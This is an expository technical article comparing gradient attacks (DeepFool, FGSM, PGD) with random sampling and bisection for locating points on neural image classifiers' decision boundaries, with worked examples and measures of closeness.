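# Finding points on a neural classifier's decision boundary: gradient attacks compared with random sampling

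## Decision boundaries and the search for points on them

A neural classifier is a neural network that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as the ten digits for images of handwritten numerals. Its decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest-scoring classes tie, so that a tiny change to the input can switch the label. Researchers look for points on this boundary in two broad ways. Some methods, such as DeepFool and projected gradient descent (PGD), follow the network's gradients, which give the direction in which a small change to the input moves the scores fastest. Others draw inputs, directions or pairs of inputs at random and check where the label changes. Interest in the subject grew out of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but enough to cross the boundary and make the network mislabel them.

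### Scores, regions and ties

A classifier is a function $f: \mathbb{R}^d \to \mathbb{R}^c$ that takes $d$ numbers and returns $c$ scores, one per class. The label is the class with the highest score. A 28×28 greyscale digit from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has $d = 784$. A small colour picture from the CIFAR-10 dataset has 3,072 numbers, and a photograph from the larger ImageNet dataset, at the usual 224×224 size, has 150,528. Many networks end with a softmax step, which turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1 and that people read as probabilities. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so it doesn't change the decision boundary.

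The inputs that share label $i$ make up the decision region of class $i$. The pairwise boundary between classes $i$ and $j$ is the set of inputs where $f_i(x) = f_j(x)$ and no other score is higher, and the whole decision boundary is the union of these pieces (*Decision Potential Surface*, 2025). Karimi, Derr and Tang (2019), in *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, define the boundary between two classes by the equation alone, without the condition on other scores. If three classes have probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the equation holds for the first two, but the label is the third and a small change to the input will not alter it. The extra condition is unnecessary when there are only two classes.

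Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, define an input as being on the boundary if every ball around it, however small, contains two points that the network classifies differently. If the scores vary continuously, the two leading scores must be tied at such an input. This definition differs from one based on ties only in odd cases, such as a whole patch of inputs on which two leading scores are equal. Burfitt and colleagues note that for two classes and a network with smooth internal functions, gradient-descent training from random starting weights gives, with probability 1, a boundary that is a surface of $d-1$ dimensions. Such a surface has no thickness, so a randomly drawn input has no chance of landing exactly on it. In practice, "boundary point" therefore means a point within a stated tolerance of the boundary,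 measured either by distance or by output gap (the difference between the two leading scores, which is zero on the boundary).

### Distance, in an example small enough to check by hand

The simplest boundary belongs to a linear classifier, which computes $w \cdot x + b$ and picks a class by the sign. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes the boundary as a hyperplane, the flat surface that splits the input space in two. Take two input numbers and two classes, A and B, and let the score of B minus the score of A be

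$$g(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 10.$$

The boundary is the line $3x_1 + 4x_2 = 10$, and the origin, where $g = -10$, is in class A.

Both the point on the line nearest the origin and its distance from the origin depend on the norm, the rule for measuring the size of a change. The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single number. The nearest boundary point is $(1.2, 1.6)$ in $\ell_2$, at distance 2, and $(1.43, 1.43)$ in $\ell_\infty$, at distance 1.43.

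Distances measured in different norms are not directly comparable. For example, changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 of the brightness range is a change of 0.03 in $\ell_\infty$ and about 1.7 in $\ell_2$.

### Gradients, and who can compute them

The gradient of a function with respect to its input is the list of its $d$ partial derivatives, each of which is the rate at which the function rises as one input number alone increases. In the example, the gradient of $g$ is $(3, 4)$ everywhere, which is perpendicular to the boundary line. Moving from the origin along the gradient leads to $(1.2, 1.6)$, the nearest boundary point in $\ell_2$. Moving along the gradient's signs, $(1, 1)$, leads to the nearest boundary point in $\ell_\infty$. For a linear classifier, one gradient is therefore enough to find the nearest boundary point in either norm.

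A deep network is not linear, so its gradient changes from place to place. The direction that looks shortest from the starting input may lead away from the boundary or to a more distant part of it, which is why gradient attacks usually take several steps and recompute the gradient at each. Each recomputation takes little compute, because a single backward pass through the layers, the same kind used to calculate derivatives with respect to the weights in training, gives the derivatives with respect to all $d$ input numbers at once.

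Computing gradients directly requires access to the network's internals. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the architecture. Finding boundary points requires less knowledge, because the weights and the architecture are enough to differentiate the scores. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, distinguish this setting from two more restricted ones, in which an outsider can submit inputs and receive either all the scores or only the predicted label. With the scores, the outsider can still estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and measuring how the scores change. The label alone provides much less information, because it does not change until the input crosses the boundary.

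### Random draws with and without memory

Unguided sampling means drawing inputs, directions or pairs at random, without using information from earlier draws. Its simplest form, drawing points uniformly across the whole input space, works well on toy problems. *On the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes test points drawn this way for a simulated problem and coloured by predicted label, so the boundary appears as the curve between the two colours.

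Sampling points throughout the input space stops working as $d$ grows. Burfitt and colleagues note that a regular grid with 100 positions along each axis has 10,000 points in two dimensions and $100^d$ in $d$. Karimi and colleagues add that even with only 100 input dimensions, random draws have an extremely low chance of resembling real data, let alone of falling near the boundary. For images, the useful unguided methods therefore search along lines. One can move from a starting image in a random direction until the label changes, or search between two images with different labels. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, used the first method, with 100 random directions in each subspace they studied. Their approach is a hybrid, because they first used an optimisation-based attack to choose subspaces in which the boundary was close.

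Label-only search also relies on random draws and needs only labels, but it uses earlier results to choose later queries. HopSkipJumpAttack, the algorithm of Chen and colleagues, starts at a boundary point, tries many small random steps around it, and records which of them cross the boundary. It averages the results into an estimate of the gradient's direction, moves in that direction, returns to the boundary and repeats. In unguided sampling, earlier draws do not inform later ones, so extra draws help only by giving more candidates from which to keep the best.

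### Bisection

Nearly every method covered here can finish with bisection. If two inputs have different labels, the label must change somewhere on the straight segment between them, as *Analysis of Generalizability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) points out. Bisection finds such a point by testing the midpoint, keeping the half whose endpoints have different labels, and repeating.

In the two-number example, the segment from the origin (class A) to the point $(4, 0)$, where $g = 2$ and the label is B, crosses the decision boundary. The midpoint $(2, 0)$ is in A, so the label changes between 2 and 4. The next midpoint, 3, is in A, then 3.5 is in B, and 3.25 is in A. These four halvings narrow the segment from length 4 to 0.25, and the remaining piece contains the true crossing at 3.33. In general, $k$ halvings of a segment of length $L$ leave a piece of length $L/2^k$. Twenty halvings shorten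 the segment about a million-fold, and each takes one run of the classifier. Stepping along the segment at a fixed spacing, as *Analysis of Generalizability of Deep Neural Networks* does, would take about a million runs for the same precision.

Chen and colleagues set their stopping tolerance by the size of the input. Their formula for the $\ell_2$ norm gives 18 halvings for a CIFAR-10 image and 26 for an ImageNet image. They note that the result is never exactly on the boundary, and their search returns whichever end of the final interval has the new label. Karimi and colleagues stop when the probabilities of the two classes differ by less than a small threshold, such as 0.0001. The distance this gap corresponds to depends on how steeply the scores change at that point.

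Several things can go wrong, none of them fatal:

- With more than two classes the midpoint may belong to a third. The algorithm of Karimi and colleagues, which wants the boundary between two particular classes, gives up when this happens. Asking only whether the label still matches the starting input avoids the failure, at the price of not choosing which class lies on the other side.
- The segment may cross the boundary more than once, in which case bisection returns one crossing, and not necessarily the first. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) reports a single crossing on the lines between most pairs of images.
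- Computer arithmetic sets a floor. Graphics processors add long lists of numbers in an order that varies from run to run, and rounding makes the total depend on the order. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, ran a linear classifier with 1,000 inputs 1,000 times on one fixed point of its boundary. The output, which should have been zero, varied by about $\pm 0.9 \times 10^{-9}$ in 64-bit arithmetic, and they saw larger variation at lower precision. Halving beyond that scale measures noise.

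### Why every point found is an upper bound

Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, define the distance from an input $x$ to the decision boundary as the smallest distance between $x$ and any input with a different label. So if an input $\tilde{x}$ has a different label, however it was found, the true distance is at most $\|x - \tilde{x}\|$. *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020) uses this inequality to estimate boundary distances from adversarial images. In the example above, bisection along the horizontal axis found a crossing 3.33 from the origin, so the boundary is at most 3.33 away. The actual distance is 2.

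A point found by searching gives only an upper bound on the distance to the boundary. Showing that the boundary is at least some distance $r$ away requires ruling out a change of label at every point within $r$, which no number of failed searches can do. Verification algorithms attempt this, and *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019) describes them as supplying the exact distance or a lower bound, while attacks supply an upper bound. The exact distance can be hard to compute. Marro and Lombardi proved that deciding whether a ReLU network (one built from sums, multiplications by constants and a function that replaces negative numbers with zero) changes its label within a given distance is NP-complete, so no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. This is a worst-case result, proved with networks built to encode logical formulas, and networks trained on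 pictures may be easier.

When two methods start from the same input and use the same norm, the one that finds the shorter distance to the boundary is closer to the true minimum, even if that minimum is unknown. It is therefore possible to run several methods and keep the smallest distance. But even if all the methods agree, their distances may be too high.

Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, tracked the average distance from images to the boundary during training on three image sets. They concluded that, after a jump in the first pass through the data, the boundary moves closer. They measured distance with DeepFool, which gives an upper bound, so strictly they showed only that this bound fell. Their conclusion is probably right, but the same curve would appear if the boundary stayed put and DeepFool became better at finding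 close points on it.

### Closer to what?

Which boundary points are useful depends on the purpose. Measuring robustness requires the point nearest a given input, since it gives the smallest change that alters the classifier's decision. Describing the boundary's shape requires representative points, and a collection of unusually close ones could mislead. Burfitt and colleagues, for example, estimate the boundary's volume and find that smaller volumes go with higher accuracy in convolutional networks, and less reliably in fully connected ones. Boundary points can also help explain decisions. *Towards Personalized Treatment Plan* (2025) applies bisection between correctly classified points of two classes, such as healthy and unhealthy, to build counterfactual explanations, which state what would have to be different for the classifier to decide otherwise. For this use, the point should be near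 the person's own record and describe a person who could exist.

Whether gradient attacks or random sampling gets closer to the decision boundary depends on what "closer" means. If it means a small output gap, the methods hardly differ, because twenty or thirty bisection steps bring either one very near a tie. A more useful comparison is how far each method's boundary point lies from the starting input, relative to the nearest boundary point. Mickisch and colleagues offer a reason to expect random directions to do badly on this measure. Networks tend to withstand random noise but fail under tiny chosen changes, which suggests that the boundary is close in a few directions and much farther away in most. Calculation and experiment are needed to determine how much farther it is, and whether gradients reliably find the close directions.

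## Four ways to measure how close a boundary point is

Suppose a search starts from an input $x$ and returns a point $z$. "Close to the boundary" can then refer to any of four measurements:

- the output gap at $z$, between its two leading scores;
- the point's own distance to the boundary, from $z$ to the closest tie in any direction;
- the distance from $x$ to $z$, and with it the distance ratio, which divides that distance by the distance from $x$ to its nearest boundary point, so that 1 is perfect;
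- the angle between the displacement $z - x$ and the boundary's normal, the direction perpendicular to the boundary.

The output gap and the point's own distance take no account of where the search started.

### Three points and one straight boundary

In this example, the starting point is $(0,0)$ and the score of class B minus the score of class A is $x_1 - 1$. The boundary is the vertical line $x_1 = 1$, and the nearest boundary point is $(1,0)$. Distances here are in $\ell_2$.

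| Point | Output gap | Own distance to the boundary | Distance from the start | Distance ratio | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0° |
| $(1,10)$ | 0 | 0 | 10.05 | 10.05 | 84° |
| $(1.2,0)$ | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0° |

The point $(1,10)$ has an output gap of zero, so it is better than $(1.2,0)$ on that measure, but $(1.2,0)$ is better on distance because it is about eight times closer to the start. The angle at $(1,10)$ is large because the path from the start runs almost parallel to the boundary. The angle at $(1.2,0)$ is zero even though the point has overshot the boundary, so the angle does not detect overshooting.

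The two kinds of error also differ in how hard they are to fix. Bisection between $(1.2,0)$ and the start brings the point as close to $(1,0)$ as desired. It can't improve $(1,10)$, which is already on the boundary. To improve that point, a method must find the right direction along the boundary and move it ten units.

For a flat boundary in $\ell_2$, the distance ratio of a boundary point is exactly $1/\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle. This relation fails on a curved boundary, so the ratio and the angle have to be measured separately.

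### The output gap and the distance to the boundary

The scale of a network's scores is arbitrary. Multiplying every score by ten leaves all the labels and the boundary where they were but makes every output gap ten times larger. A gap of 0.2 therefore means little until one knows how fast the scores change. *Boundary-Aware Quantization* (2026), a study of how rounding a network's weights moves its boundary, estimates the distance by combining the gap with its gradient:

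$$\rho(z) = \frac{|g(z)|}{\|\nabla g(z)\|_2},$$

where $g$ is the difference between the two classes' scores. This is a first-order estimate, meaning that it treats the scores as linear around $z$. For the linear classifier of the previous section, with $g = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 10$, it gives $10/5 = 2$ at the origin, which is exact. For a deep network it is reliable only near the boundary. It also shows what a tolerance on the gap is worth: a gap of 0.0001 is a distance of about 0.0001 where the gradient has length 1, and could be a distance of a whole unit where the gradient has length 0.0001.

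Using probabilities instead of raw scores adds another distortion. With two classes, a score gap of 10 gives a probability gap of 0.9999, and doubling the score gap to 20 raises the probability gap by less than 0.0001. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) points out that probabilities saturate quickly away from the boundary and lose information about distance. Close to a tie, the two gaps are nearly proportional, so the problem disappears. The gap between the top two scores is a better candidate for measuring distance than the largest raw score, which the paper treats as proportional to the distance from the boundary. That proportionality can't hold in general, because adding 5 to every score raises the largest one without changing the point's distance from the boundary.

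Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, tested the score gap as a measure of closeness on 32 networks trained to resist adversarial examples. For each of 10,000 test images, they recorded the score gap and the $\ell_\infty$ distance to the nearest boundary point, estimated with a gradient attack called FAB. They compared the ranking of images by score gap with the ranking by distance using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when the orders agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. For thirty networks, $\tau$ was between 0.68 and 0.85, and for the other two it was 0.43 and 0.28.

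At $\tau = 0.28$, the image with the smaller gap is nearer the boundary in about 64% of randomly chosen pairs. At $\tau = 0.85$, it is nearer in about 92%. On the weakest network, a gap threshold that catches 95% of the images within 8/255 of the boundary also flags 83% of the images farther away, compared with 12% on the best network.

The distances are upper bounds from a gradient attack, so the true distances may be smaller. As a check, Ngnawé and colleagues compared the share of images with distances above 8/255 to the networks' accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. The two differed by 1.3 percentage points on average for CIFAR-10 and by 0.48 for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. All the networks were robust, so the result may not hold for networks trained in the ordinary way.

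If the gap cannot change by more than $L$ per unit of distance, then a point with gap $g$ is at least $g/L$ from the boundary. This is only a minimum distance, so a point with a small gap can still be far from the boundary.

### The distance from the start and its unknown denominator

The denominator of the distance ratio is the distance to the nearest boundary point, which nobody knows for a large network. Two substitutes for this distance are common.

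One way is to solve the minimisation problem directly. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* minimises the distance to the starting image, subject to two classes having equal softmax outputs and no other class having a higher one. The problem is nonconvex, so it can have several local solutions, and no optimiser is guaranteed to find the closest point. The optimisers in the study almost always converged to the same point, though interior-point algorithms found closer points for fewer than 5% of images. This agreement suggests that the shared point is usually the closest, but the evidence is weaker if the optimisers all started at the image itself, because they could then have reached the same local solution.

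The other substitute is the smallest distance found by any of a large set of attacks. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) ran 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks and recorded this distance for each image. They score an attack by how much of a network's accuracy it removes as the permitted distance grows, relative to how much the best attack on each image would remove. A score of 1 means the attack matched the best result on every image. This kind of comparison makes attacks look better than they are when all of them miss the true minimum. If the best distances found are 5% above the true minimum, an attack that matches them has a measured ratio of 1 and a true ratio of 1.05.

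Other ratios are easy to mistake for this one. Garaev, Rasheed and Khan (2023), in *Not So Robust After All*, give a robustness formula that divides the length of DeepFool's change by the length of the image. This adjusts for the size of the image but does not measure how far DeepFool fell short. They also describe DeepFool as equal to projecting a point onto the boundary, which is true for a linear classifier but not in general. Mickisch and colleagues, who also rely on DeepFool, note more carefully that the changed image is not necessarily on the boundary, because the attack runs until the label has changed and may stop at the equivalent of $(1.2, 0)$.

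### The angle, which needs no denominator

If $z$ is on the boundary and the displacement from $x$ is not perpendicular to it, part of the displacement runs along the boundary. Sliding $z$ back along the boundary then shortens the path. So at a nearest boundary point in $\ell_2$ the displacement and the normal must line up. Chen and colleagues measure this by the cosine of the angle between them,

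$$r = \frac{\langle z - x,\ \nabla g(z)\rangle}{\|z - x\|_2\,\|\nabla g(z)\|_2},$$

with $g$ positive on the side of the new label. They point out that $r = 1$ exactly when $z$ is a stationary point of the least-distance problem, meaning that no tiny slide along the boundary shortens the path to first order. Checking this takes one gradient and no knowledge of the true minimum.

A zero angle is necessary but not sufficient for a boundary point to be the nearest one. Let class A be the inside of a circle of radius 5 around the origin, and start at $(1,0)$. The nearest boundary point is $(5,0)$, at distance 4. The angle is also zero at $(-5,0)$, which is the farthest boundary point, at distance 6.

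Chen and colleagues prove that a version of their method with exact gradients converges to a stationary point if the scores are smooth and the gradient stays away from zero on the boundary. After $t$ steps, $1 - r$ is at most a constant times $t^{q-1}$, where $q$ is a step-size setting between ½ and 1. The theorem therefore bounds the angle but not the distance ratio.

The test also depends on the norm and on the limits of the input. For the line $3x_1 + 4x_2 = 10$ and a start at the origin, the nearest point in $\ell_\infty$ is $(1.43, 1.43)$, where the angle is about 8°. Cinà and colleagues write the limits for images as a box, with every input number between 0 and 1. If the limits exclude the nearest point, the angle at the nearest permitted point can be nonzero even in $\ell_2$. For example, if neither coordinate may exceed 1.5, the $\ell_2$ answer for the same line changes from $(1.2,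 1.6)$ to $(1.33, 1.5)$, where the angle is about 5°.

### When every method gets the same output gap

Karimi and colleagues relied on the output gap in an experiment with DeepDIG, their method for finding points on the boundary between two chosen classes. DeepDIG trains an autoencoder, a network that reproduces its input, to turn images from class $s$ into near-copies that the classifier labels $t$. A second autoencoder turns these into near-copies that the classifier labels $s$ again. DeepDIG then bisects between the two altered versions of each image.

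The DeepDIG paper compared its method with two simpler ways of choosing the endpoints. One paired training images of the two classes at random, and the other paired each image with the nearest image of the other class, measured in the network's internal representation. All three methods used the same bisection, which stopped when the two class probabilities were within 0.0001 of each other and gave up on a pair if a midpoint fell in a third class. The tests covered six networks, two for each of three image sets, and one pair of classes per set (automobiles and birds for CIFAR-10).

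The average output gap was between $4.3 \times 10^{-5}$ and $4.5 \times 10^{-5}$ in 15 of the 18 combinations of network and method. The other three appear as roughly $4 \times 10^{-4}$, which is impossible if every accepted point had a gap below $10^{-4}$, so their exponents are probably misprinted.

The stopping rule alone predicts the common value. Call the tolerance $\beta$. Very close to a crossing the gap changes at a nearly steady rate, so the first midpoint to qualify is about equally likely to have any gap from 0 to $\beta$, which suggests an average of $\beta/2$. The true average is a little lower, because once the interval is short enough its midpoint has to land closer than $\beta$. Averaging over segments of widely varying steepness gives

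$$\beta\,\frac{1 - \ln 2}{\ln 2} \approx 0.44\,\beta,$$

or $4.4 \times 10^{-5}$ for this tolerance. How the method chose its endpoints does not enter the calculation. A tolerance half as large would have halved the gaps for DeepDIG and for random pairs alike.

The methods did differ in how often they produced a point at all. The percentages of pairs that succeeded on four of the networks were:

| Network | DeepDIG | Random pairs | Nearest pairs |
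|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 98.7 | 79.3 | 86.5 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 99.2 | 48.5 | 22.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 70.6 | 12.1 | 13.6 |
| CIFAR-10, GoogleNet | 73.7 | 14.0 | 38.5 |

On the two Fashion-MNIST networks (small pictures of clothing), DeepDIG succeeded on more than 93% of pairs and the alternatives on 8% to 34%. Karimi and colleagues explain that DeepDIG's endpoints are very close to the boundary, so the segment between them is less likely to pass through a third class. Much of the advantage thus depends on requiring the boundary to be the one between $s$ and $t$, since a third class on the segment does not cause bisection to fail if it accepts any change of label.

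The experiment shows that guided endpoints fail less often than random pairs under a two-class rule, and that the resulting points look more like real images than the blends random pairs produce. It does not show that gradient attacks find closer boundary points than random sampling. DeepDIG's search uses autoencoders, which learn from the classifier's derivatives but are neither PGD nor DeepFool. Karimi and colleagues also did not report how far each method's points lay from a starting image, so the distance ratios are unknown.

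### The network's boundary and the task's

A task can have its own boundary, where the correct answer changes, in addition to the boundary of a particular network. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, built a task in which a computer can check the correct answer. Each image shows a curve, and the question is whether it crosses itself. A code of 1,200 numbers generates each curve, so one can change the code slightly, redraw the curve and recompute the correct label.

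One study estimated the distance from a curve to the task's boundary by searching the space of codes. It used PGD, guided by a second network trained on a different family of curves, to push the code towards the other class at nine sizes of change, from 0.01875 to 4.8. The smallest size at which the correct label changed gives an upper bound on the distance.

The network they studied learned from 66 million images and classified 98.75% of test images correctly. About 6% of ordinary test images lay within 0.01875 of the task's boundary, compared with 53% of those the network got wrong, so its ordinary mistakes were mostly on hard cases. Then they attacked the pixels. A change of $\ell_2$ length 0.15, which is very hard to see, cut accuracy to 12.86%, and the resulting errors were no closer to the task's boundary than ordinary images were. For most images, then, the network's boundary was a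 tiny step away in pixels while the nearest curve with a different correct answer was not especially near. (The pixel and code distances are in different units, so one can't subtract them.)

Training the same kind of network on images with added random noise brought the two boundaries closer together. Accuracy under the 0.15 attack rose to 92.84%, and the remaining errors were mostly near the task's boundary. This measurement isn't possible for photographs, because no formula gives the correct label. Some photographs don't even have a single correct label. Kindermans and Staats cite an ImageNet photograph that prominently shows both a dog and a pile of cherries.

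So a claim that one method finds the "true" boundary more closely needs a different test depending on what "true" refers to:

- If the claim is that the network really is undecided at the point, the output gap or the point's own distance is enough.
- If it is that the method finds the true minimum distance, the reference is still the network's boundary, but the evidence has to be a distance ratio. A zero angle is only a partial check.
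- If it is that the points show what the network's boundary is truly like overall, no measure of a single point will do, because the question is about which points a method tends to return.
- If it is that the points lie where one kind of thing truly turns into another, the reference is the task's boundary. Gradients and random draws both get their labels from the network, so someone has to supply correct labels from outside it.

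## How DeepFool, PGD and their successors reach the boundary

Gradient attacks come in two kinds. Minimum-norm attacks, such as DeepFool, look for the smallest change to an input that alters its label. Bounded attacks, such as PGD, set a maximum size for the change and look for the most damaging change within that limit. Only minimum-norm attacks aim for the nearest boundary point, but a bounded attack can also find a boundary point with some extra work.

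One example, small enough to check by hand, will do for all of them. The input $z$ has two numbers, and the score of class B minus the score of class A is

$$g(z) = z_1^2 + 2z_2 - 4.$$

The search starts at $(1,0)$, where $g = -3$ and the label is A. The boundary is the parabola $z_1^2 + 2z_2 = 4$. Setting the derivative of the distance to zero gives $z_1^3 - 2z_1 - 2 = 0$, which has one real solution, so the nearest boundary point is $(1.769, 0.435)$, at an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.884.

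### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, extended the one-gradient method for linear classifiers to networks by treating the network as linear for one step, moving, and making a new linear approximation at the new point. With two classes the procedure is:

1. Compute $g$ and its gradient at the current point $z$.
2. Replace $g$ by its linear approximation there, whose boundary is a hyperplane.
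3. Move to the nearest point on that hyperplane: $z \leftarrow z - \dfrac{g(z)}{\|\nabla g(z)\|_2^2}\,\nabla g(z)$.
4. Go back to step 1 if the label is still the original one.
5. Multiply the total change by 1.02.

The length of each step is $|g|/\|\nabla g\|_2$, the first-order distance estimate from the previous section.

In the example, the gradient at the start is $(2,2)$, with squared length 8, so the first step is $\frac{3}{8}(2,2) = (0.75, 0.75)$. It ends at $(1.75, 0.75)$, where $g = 0.56$ and the label is B. DeepFool therefore stops after one step, 1.061 from the start (1.082 with the extra 2%). The step was too long because $g$ rises faster than its linear approximation. Bisection back towards the start finds the crossing at $(1.646, 0.646)$, 0.913 from the start. This is still 3% more than the minimum because the direction is slightly wrong and bisection can't change it.

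Here the point has already crossed without the extra 2%, but the extra matters when the search approaches from the other side. From $(3,0)$, which is in B, successive steps take $g$ from 5 to 0.56 to 0.011, but $g$ never becomes negative, because a convex function never falls below its linear approximation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that in practice DeepFool often converges to the boundary without crossing it. Lengthening the whole change by 2% takes the point across.

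With more than two classes, DeepFool computes the score gap and its gradient for every rival class, then steps toward the class with the smallest ratio of gap to gradient length, which is the estimated distance to the boundary. Suppose one rival's score is 1 below the current class's, with a gradient of length 0.5, and another's is 3 below, with a gradient of length 3. The estimated distances are 2 and 1, so DeepFool steps toward the second rival even though its score is lower. Each step needs the gradients of all the rival scores, nine for CIFAR-10 and 999 for ImageNet, unless one shortens the list.

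With two classes, DeepFool is Newton's method for finding a zero of $g$. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that it usually changed the label in fewer than three iterations. They call the multiclass algorithm greedy and don't guarantee that it finds the smallest change to the input.

### The first comparison, with FGSM

When DeepFool appeared, the quick alternative was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It uses the gradient of the loss, the penalty for wrong answers that training tries to reduce, and takes a single step that raises it:

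$$z = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L(x)).$$

FGSM moves every input number by exactly $\varepsilon$, so $\varepsilon$ is the budget in $\ell_\infty$. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that FGSM's designers built it for speed, not to find the smallest change. In the example, FGSM moves along $(1,1)$ and reaches the boundary at $\varepsilon = 0.646$, which is the exact $\ell_\infty$ distance, but the method doesn't compute that value. With $\varepsilon = 0.6$ the label doesn't change, and with $\varepsilon = 1$ the step is 55% too long.

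Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared the two attacks on six networks. They divided the size of each change by the size of the image and averaged the results over the test images.

| Network | DeepFool, $\ell_2$ | FGSM, $\ell_2$ | FGSM ÷ DeepFool, $\ell_2$ | FGSM ÷ DeepFool, $\ell_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 0.20 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.11 | 0.39 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
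| CIFAR-10, Network in Network | 0.023 | 0.12 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | 0.030 | 0.13 | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| ImageNet, CaffeNet | 0.0027 | 0.035 | 13 | not reported |
| ImageNet, GoogLeNet | 0.0019 | 0.047 | 25 | not reported |

The DeepFool paper summarised its $\ell_2$ results as changes about 5 times smaller than FGSM's, and an order of magnitude smaller on ImageNet. The setup exaggerates this advantage in two ways. First, FGSM is an $\ell_\infty$ attack, and the advantage shrank to between 2 and 3 times when both attacks were measured in $\ell_\infty$. Second, FGSM used one value of $\varepsilon$ for all the images, the smallest that made the network misclassify 90% of them. Easy images therefore received the same large change as hard ones, whereas DeepFool fitted its change to each image. Bisecting along each FGSM change to find the boundary would have removed this second handicap.

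An older attack that solves a series of optimisation problems came much closer to matching DeepFool. Its changes were between 4% and 30% larger than DeepFool's on the four smaller networks, but it took seconds per image, while DeepFool took between 0.05 and 1.1 seconds.

FGSM is still useful for quickly getting an upper bound on the distance from a point to the boundary. Burfitt and colleagues used it this way in their 2026 experiments because their method needed a fast attack.

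### PGD

PGD repeats the FGSM step with a smaller step size and keeps the total change within the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test of robustness. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) writes the update for any norm. In the notation used here it is

$$z \leftarrow \Pi\big(z + \eta\,u(z)\big),$$

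where $u$ is the direction of unit length that raises the loss fastest, $\eta$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection. For $\ell_2$, $u$ is the gradient divided by its length, and the projection shortens any change longer than $\varepsilon$ to length $\varepsilon$. For $\ell_\infty$, $u$ is the sign of the gradient, and the projection clips each input number's change to $\pm\varepsilon$. The search starts from a random point within the budget and runs for a fixed number of steps. For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01. For training on CIFAR-10 they used a budget of 8, on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, and 7 steps of 2.

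This procedure has no rule for stopping at the boundary. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss for an input of class A is $\ln(1 + e^{g})$, which keeps rising as the input moves deeper into B. In the example, the loss is 0.05 at the start, 0.69 on the boundary and 2.90 where PGD ends with an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.5. PGD therefore tends to use its whole budget. If the budget is larger than the distance to the boundary, PGD usually ends past the boundary, and if the budget is smaller, PGD can't reach it.

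That run uses $\eta = 0.5$ and omits the random start to make it reproducible. The first two steps lead to $(1.354, 0.354)$ and $(1.756, 0.651)$. The label changes at the second step, about 1.0 from the start, but PGD continues. The fourth step would take the point outside the circle of radius 1.5, so PGD projects it back onto the circle, and the point then slides along it. After 20 steps it is at $(2.38, 0.58)$, close to the point on the circle where the loss is highest.

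With several classes, a high loss doesn't guarantee a wrong label. If the true class has probability 0.3 and seven rivals have 0.1 each, the loss is 1.20 and the label is still right. If the true class has 0.45 and one rival has 0.55, the loss is only 0.80 but the label is wrong. Many later attacks avoid this problem by reducing the gap between the true class and its strongest rival instead.

### From a PGD endpoint to a boundary point

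Bisecting between the start and the PGD endpoint finds the boundary with little computation. In the example, it gives a crossing at a distance of 0.889, 0.6% above the minimum. DeepFool's bisected point is 3% above the minimum, but DeepFool uses only one gradient, compared with twenty for PGD.

PGD's result also depends on the budget. The direction with the highest loss at radius 1.5 differs slightly from the direction of the nearest boundary point, and the difference grows with the radius. Started from $(1,0)$ with a budget of 3, PGD finds a direction in which the boundary is 0.912 away, almost as far as in DeepFool's direction.

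Searching over budgets solves this problem. With two classes, the search shrinks the budget until the region it allows only just touches the boundary. The point of highest loss in that region is then the nearest boundary point. In the example, the search ends at a budget of 0.884. The method is exact only if PGD finds the highest loss at every budget, which isn't guaranteed for a deep network. It also needs more gradients. Ten halvings of the budget with 20 steps each take 200, whereas bisecting one endpoint takes none beyond the original 20.

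*ABLE* (2025), a method for explaining individual predictions, uses a version of the budget search. It starts with a small budget and raises it by a fixed amount, such as 0.1, until the attack changes the label. It then attacks the altered input to restore the original label, which gives two points with the boundary between them. With steps of 0.1, the first point's budget can exceed the smallest successful budget by up to 0.1. Bisection between the two points would remove that error.

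The random start matters because different starts lead to different endpoints. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several images. The final losses were very similar, but the endpoints were about as far from one another as random points within the budget, and the directions from the image to them were nearly at right angles to one another. A single run therefore returns one of many possible points, and the loss does not indicate which direction has the closest boundary. With several runs, one can bisect between the image and each endpoint, then keep the boundary point closest to the image.

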